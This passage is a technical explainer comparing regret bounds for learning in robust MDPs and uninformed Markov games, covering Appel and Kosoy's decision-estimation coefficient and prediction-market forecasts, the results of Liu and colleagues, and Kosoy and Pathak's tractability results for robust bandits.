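The exponent ⅔ is worse than the usual ½ because old records mislead the learner when nature changes. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a state that causes no loss for most of the run and then a loss of 1 at every visit. If the change comes 10,000 episodes before the end of a million-episode run, the state's recorded average loss is still 0.01 when the run ends. Over those last episodes the learner suffers a total loss of 10,000, but the estimates that guide its earlier decisions add up to only about 50.

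Tian and colleagues reduce this lag by giving recent observations more weight. This leaves fewer effective observations, so the estimates are noisier, and the exponent ⅔ comes from balancing lag against noise. Liu and colleagues prove that a similar algorithm to V-OL, which periodically restarts its learning instead, can't do better in the worst case if its restart schedule is fixed.

### Hypotheses that leave some behaviour open

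Appel and Kosoy obtain the exponent ½ with a different method. Their learner starts with a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns to every policy a set of distributions over what might happen in an episode. A hypothesis is true if nature always stays within its sets. Realizability, the assumption that the class contains a true hypothesis, is much easier to satisfy this way, because a hypothesis such as "braking succeeds with probability at least 0.7" can be true of a floor whose exact behaviour nobody could write down.

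To compare a hypothesis with the evidence, the learner needs a measure of distance between sets. Appel and Kosoy use a one-sided distance:

$$D(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\;\min_{\nu\in\Phi}\;D_H(\mu,\nu)$$

Here D_H is the Hellinger distance between two distributions, whose square is 1 − Σ√(μ(o)ν(o)), summed over the possible outcomes o. The one-sided distance is zero whenever Ψ lies inside Φ. If the learner forecasts success with probability 0.8, the distance from this forecast to "at least 0.7" is zero, because 0.8 satisfies that hypothesis. The squared distance to "at least 0.9" is about 0.01. An ordinary two-sided distance would also penalise "at least 0.7" for its imprecision, because it contains probabilities far from the forecast, such as 1.

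### Weighing reward against information

In each episode the learner has to choose between a policy that looks good now and one that would test a more promising hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy measure how well it can do both with the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Write M̂ for the current forecast and r̂(π) for the reward it predicts for policy π. The coefficient is

$$\min_{p}\;\max_{\mu}\Big\{\sum_M\mu(M)\big[V_M-\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\,\hat r(\pi)\big]\;:\;\sum_M\mu(M)\,\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\big[D^2(\hat M(\pi)\to M(\pi))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}$$

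The learner chooses p, the probabilities with which it picks each policy. An imaginary opponent then spreads a total weight of at most 1 over the hypotheses. The opponent favours hypotheses that predict much more reward than the learner expects to earn, but it can put much weight only on those that data from the learner's policies would hardly distinguish from the forecast.

A learner chooses between two levers that each pay 1 or nothing. It forecasts that the left lever succeeds with probability 0.5 and the right with probability 0.2. One hypothesis is that the left lever succeeds with probability at least 0.5, and a second is that the right lever succeeds with probability at least 0.9. If the learner always pulls the left lever, it never tests the right one and may lose 0.4 per round forever. If it pulls the right lever with probability q, it expects to lose 0.3q by its own forecast, but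 the opponent can put a weight of at most ε²/(0.293q) on the second hypothesis, where 0.293 is the squared distance between success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9. For ε = 0.1, the best q is about 0.21, which gives a coefficient of 0.128. For ε = 0.01, the best q is about 0.021 and the coefficient is 0.0128.

An earlier version of the coefficient, for hypotheses with a single distribution per policy, ignores every hypothesis beyond a fixed distance. When hypotheses have a set of distributions per policy, Appel and Kosoy could not prove a regret guarantee for the hypotheses left out. In the fuzzy version, a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, at half weight.

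The complete algorithm, Estimations to Decisions, repeats these steps in every episode:

1. Produce a forecast of what each policy would lead to.
2. Find the probabilities p that attain the minimum in the coefficient, and draw a policy from them.
3. Run the policy for one episode and record the result.
4. Remove any hypothesis whose accumulated squared distance from the forecasts exceeds a limit β.

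The learner sets ε to √(β/T). If the coefficient is proportional to ε, as it is for the two levers, the loss per episode shrinks like 1/√T and the total loss grows like √T. This requires good enough forecasts, which Appel and Kosoy obtain from a simulated prediction market.

### Forecasts from a prediction market

Each hypothesis has a bettor, an account whose wealth represents the credit that the hypothesis has earned. The forecast serves as the market's odds. After outcome o, the program multiplies each hypothesis's wealth by

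$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu(o)}{\hat M(o)}}+D^2(\hat M\to M)$$

where ν is the member of the hypothesis's set that lies closest to the forecast. Suppose the forecast is 0.8 and the hypothesis is "at least 0.9". Its wealth grows by about 7% after a success and shrinks by about 28% after a failure. If the true probability is 0.8, these changes cancel on average. If it is 0.9, the wealth grows by about 3.5% per round on average.

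The algorithm sets the odds so that the total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. No bettor can keep profiting, because it would eventually have more money than the whole market. If the odds stayed at 0.8 while the true value was 0.9, a bettor that started with 1/200 of the wealth would own everything after roughly 190 rounds. But as its wealth grows, it pulls the odds towards its own set, and the opportunity for profit disappears. With 100 hypotheses and 95% confidence, the squared distances from the forecasts to a true hypothesis add up to at most about 8.3, however many rounds there are.

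A forecast can be accurate in this sense and still be too optimistic. If a lever pays 0.8 on average and the true hypothesis is "at least 0.7", a forecast of 0.9 is at distance zero from the hypothesis but above the average payoff. A learner with such forecasts could earn less than it predicted in every round without ever rejecting a hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which gains whenever the reward is lower than the forecast. This bettor can't profit forever either, so the total overestimate grows only like √T. Another bettor, which treats all outcomes as equally likely, prevents division by zero.

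### One inequality for each state

The market as described needs a finite list of hypotheses, or at least a class that a finite list can approximate. The class of all robust MDPs is too large for this, even with only a few states, because a convex set can have any number of corners. Appel and Kosoy replace each robust MDP with a much simpler one, a partial halfspace model. For each step and state, it names one recommended action and contains a single inequality about the result of that action:

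$$\mathbb E\big[r+f(s')\big]\;\ge\;c$$

Here f assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each next state, and c is a constant. The model places no constraints on the results of any other action.

To see why this is enough, let f be the robust value of the next state, c the robust value of the present state, and the recommended action the best robust one. The inequality then follows from the robust Bellman equation. Together, the inequalities for all steps and states ensure that a policy of recommended actions earns at least the original robust value. If the robot goes slowly in the earlier example, with a total variation ball of radius 0.2, the next state is worth at least 0.65 on average. The inequality keeps only this bound, so it allows a fall with probability 0.35, which the ball excludes, but the worst-case average is still 0.65.

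The learner therefore needs to learn only a policy and a list of inequalities that support its guarantee, not the shape of nature's sets. With 10 states and 10 steps, one model of this kind contains 100 inequalities with 11 numbers each.

For f to stay between 0 and 1, no state may have a robust value above 1. Appel and Kosoy ensure this by considering only robust MDPs in which nature has some way of behaving that keeps the expected total reward at 1 or less, from every point in the episode and for every policy. With a market built specially for partial halfspace models and a modified distance, β is of order H|S|² and the coefficient is of order √(H|S||A|) times ε, up to logarithms. Since ε = √(β/T), the regret is of order

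$$T\,\sqrt{H|S||A|}\;\sqrt{\frac{H|S|^2}{T}}\;=\;H\sqrt{|S|^3|A|\,T}$$

### When the new bound is better

Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, so an episode can earn up to H. Dividing their bound by H puts it on the same scale as that of Appel and Kosoy:

$$H|S|^{1/3}|A|^{1/3}T^{2/3}\qquad\text{against}\qquad H|S|^{3/2}|A|^{1/2}T^{1/2}$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller when T exceeds |S|⁷|A|, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions. With H = 10, both bounds at that point allow an average shortfall of 0.1 per episode, out of a total reward of about 1. After a hundred times as many episodes, the new bound allows 0.01 and the old one about 0.022. The improvement matters mainly for very long runs, or as evidence about what is possible in principle.

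On the same scale, the bound of Lim and colleagues is smaller than that of Appel and Kosoy by a factor of √(H|S|). This factor is 10 in the example, so the same accuracy takes a hundredth of the episodes. Appel and Kosoy's bound is larger partly because their learner does not know the sets, and partly because they let the sets change from step to step, which leaves more to learn.

The comparison with Tian and colleagues also depends on whether nature sees the learner's action before it moves. In their games, both players move at the same time. Appel and Kosoy describe these games as a special case of their framework, but their bound for robust MDPs lets nature respond to the action the learner has just taken. In an earlier paper, *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that letting nature respond lowers the benchmark. Suppose the learner earns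 1 for correctly guessing which hand holds a coin. If nature has to hide the coin first, guessing at random guarantees ½ on average. If nature can move the coin after seeing the guess, the learner is guaranteed nothing, so even a learner that always loses has no maximin regret.

For a robust MDP the two benchmarks agree, because nature can decide in advance how it would respond to each action. The 40 million figure therefore applies there. It does not apply to simultaneous games in general, for which the best known exponent remained ⅔ until *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*. In that paper Liu and colleagues prove a bound of

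$$H^{3/2}\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T}$$

where |S| counts the states at all steps together. The benchmark is also stricter than that of Tian and colleagues, since it allows nature only the behaviour it actually showed at each state during the run. The learner can't settle for a guarantee against threats that nature never carried out. When nature never changes its behaviour, this benchmark is the reward of the best policy in hindsight.

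### Mistakes in the real environment

All these bounds are on mistakes that the learner makes with the real machine. If an episode takes a minute, 40 million episodes take 76 years, and the average shortfall over that time could still be 0.1. A low average doesn't limit how bad a single episode can be, and the learner sometimes has to try a risky action to find out whether it is safe.

The bounds assume that every episode starts afresh. If a robot can break permanently in the third episode, no policy can earn any reward after it breaks. A true hypothesis must hold for every history, including one with this accident, so its sets must allow a reward of zero whatever the robot does. The guaranteed value is then zero, so a robot can have low maximin regret without avoiding the accident. Chen and colleagues' bounds for domain randomisation are similarly limited, because they require every mistake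 to be reversible.

The learner is also limited by the states it can distinguish. If the states of the pushing robot described earlier omit motor temperature, no true hypothesis about those states guarantees the gain from letting the motor cool between pushes. Hypotheses that leave some of the environment's behaviour unspecified keep the learner's guarantee valid in such a case, but the guarantee may be weak.

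### The cost of computation

Appel and Kosoy don't provide an efficient way to run their algorithm. In every episode, it has to solve a min-max problem over all policies and all remaining hypotheses. V-OL needs only a few simple updates per step, so it is the practical choice of the two even where its bound is worse. The new algorithm of Liu and colleagues is also impractical because it keeps a weight for every table of predicted losses on a fine grid. With 10 states at each of 10 steps and a million episodes, the grid has about 10⁵⁹⁶ tables.

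Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, look for a simpler problem that a program can solve in polynomial time. In a bandit problem, each round consists of a single decision, with no states to move between. In their version, the possible decisions form a ball in Euclidean space, and so do the possible outcomes. (These balls are unrelated to the uncertainty sets around a simulator.) Unknown linear equations connect the decision to the average outcome, and nature can choose anything that satisfies them. For example, when a driver sets the throttle, average speed and average fuel use might always satisfy a fixed equation, while traffic determines which of its many solutions occurs.

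Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that covers the combinations of decisions and average outcomes seen so far. It scores each decision by its worst-case reward, giving less weight to outcomes far outside the ellipsoid because nothing like them has been observed yet. It then repeats the highest-scoring decision until the average outcome lies clearly outside the ellipsoid, and enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement adds so much volume that only about log T of them can occur. Between enlargements the rewards stay close to the guaranteed value, and total regret grows like √T.

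The difficult computation is finding the decision with the highest score, because each score is the result of a minimisation. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to turn this inner minimum into a maximum, as in the formulas for balls around a simulator. This leaves a single maximisation with a few quadratic constraints, for which a polynomial-time method exists.

Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list), if the decisions form a general polytope, or if the equations may contain products of the decision, the outcome and the unknown parameters. In each case, finding the best decision is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which that task is easy but learning is still hard.

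Their stated motive is AI alignment, for which they cite the view that efficient learning without realizability is crucial.

These hardness results don't settle the case of robust MDPs with few states. With a known rectangular uncertainty set, the robust Bellman equation makes planning easy, even though next-state distributions form a simplex. Appel and Kosoy left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm for these MDPs can achieve regret proportional to √T, with a factor polynomial in H, |S| and |A|. Kosoy and Pathak suggest that their techniques might help design one.
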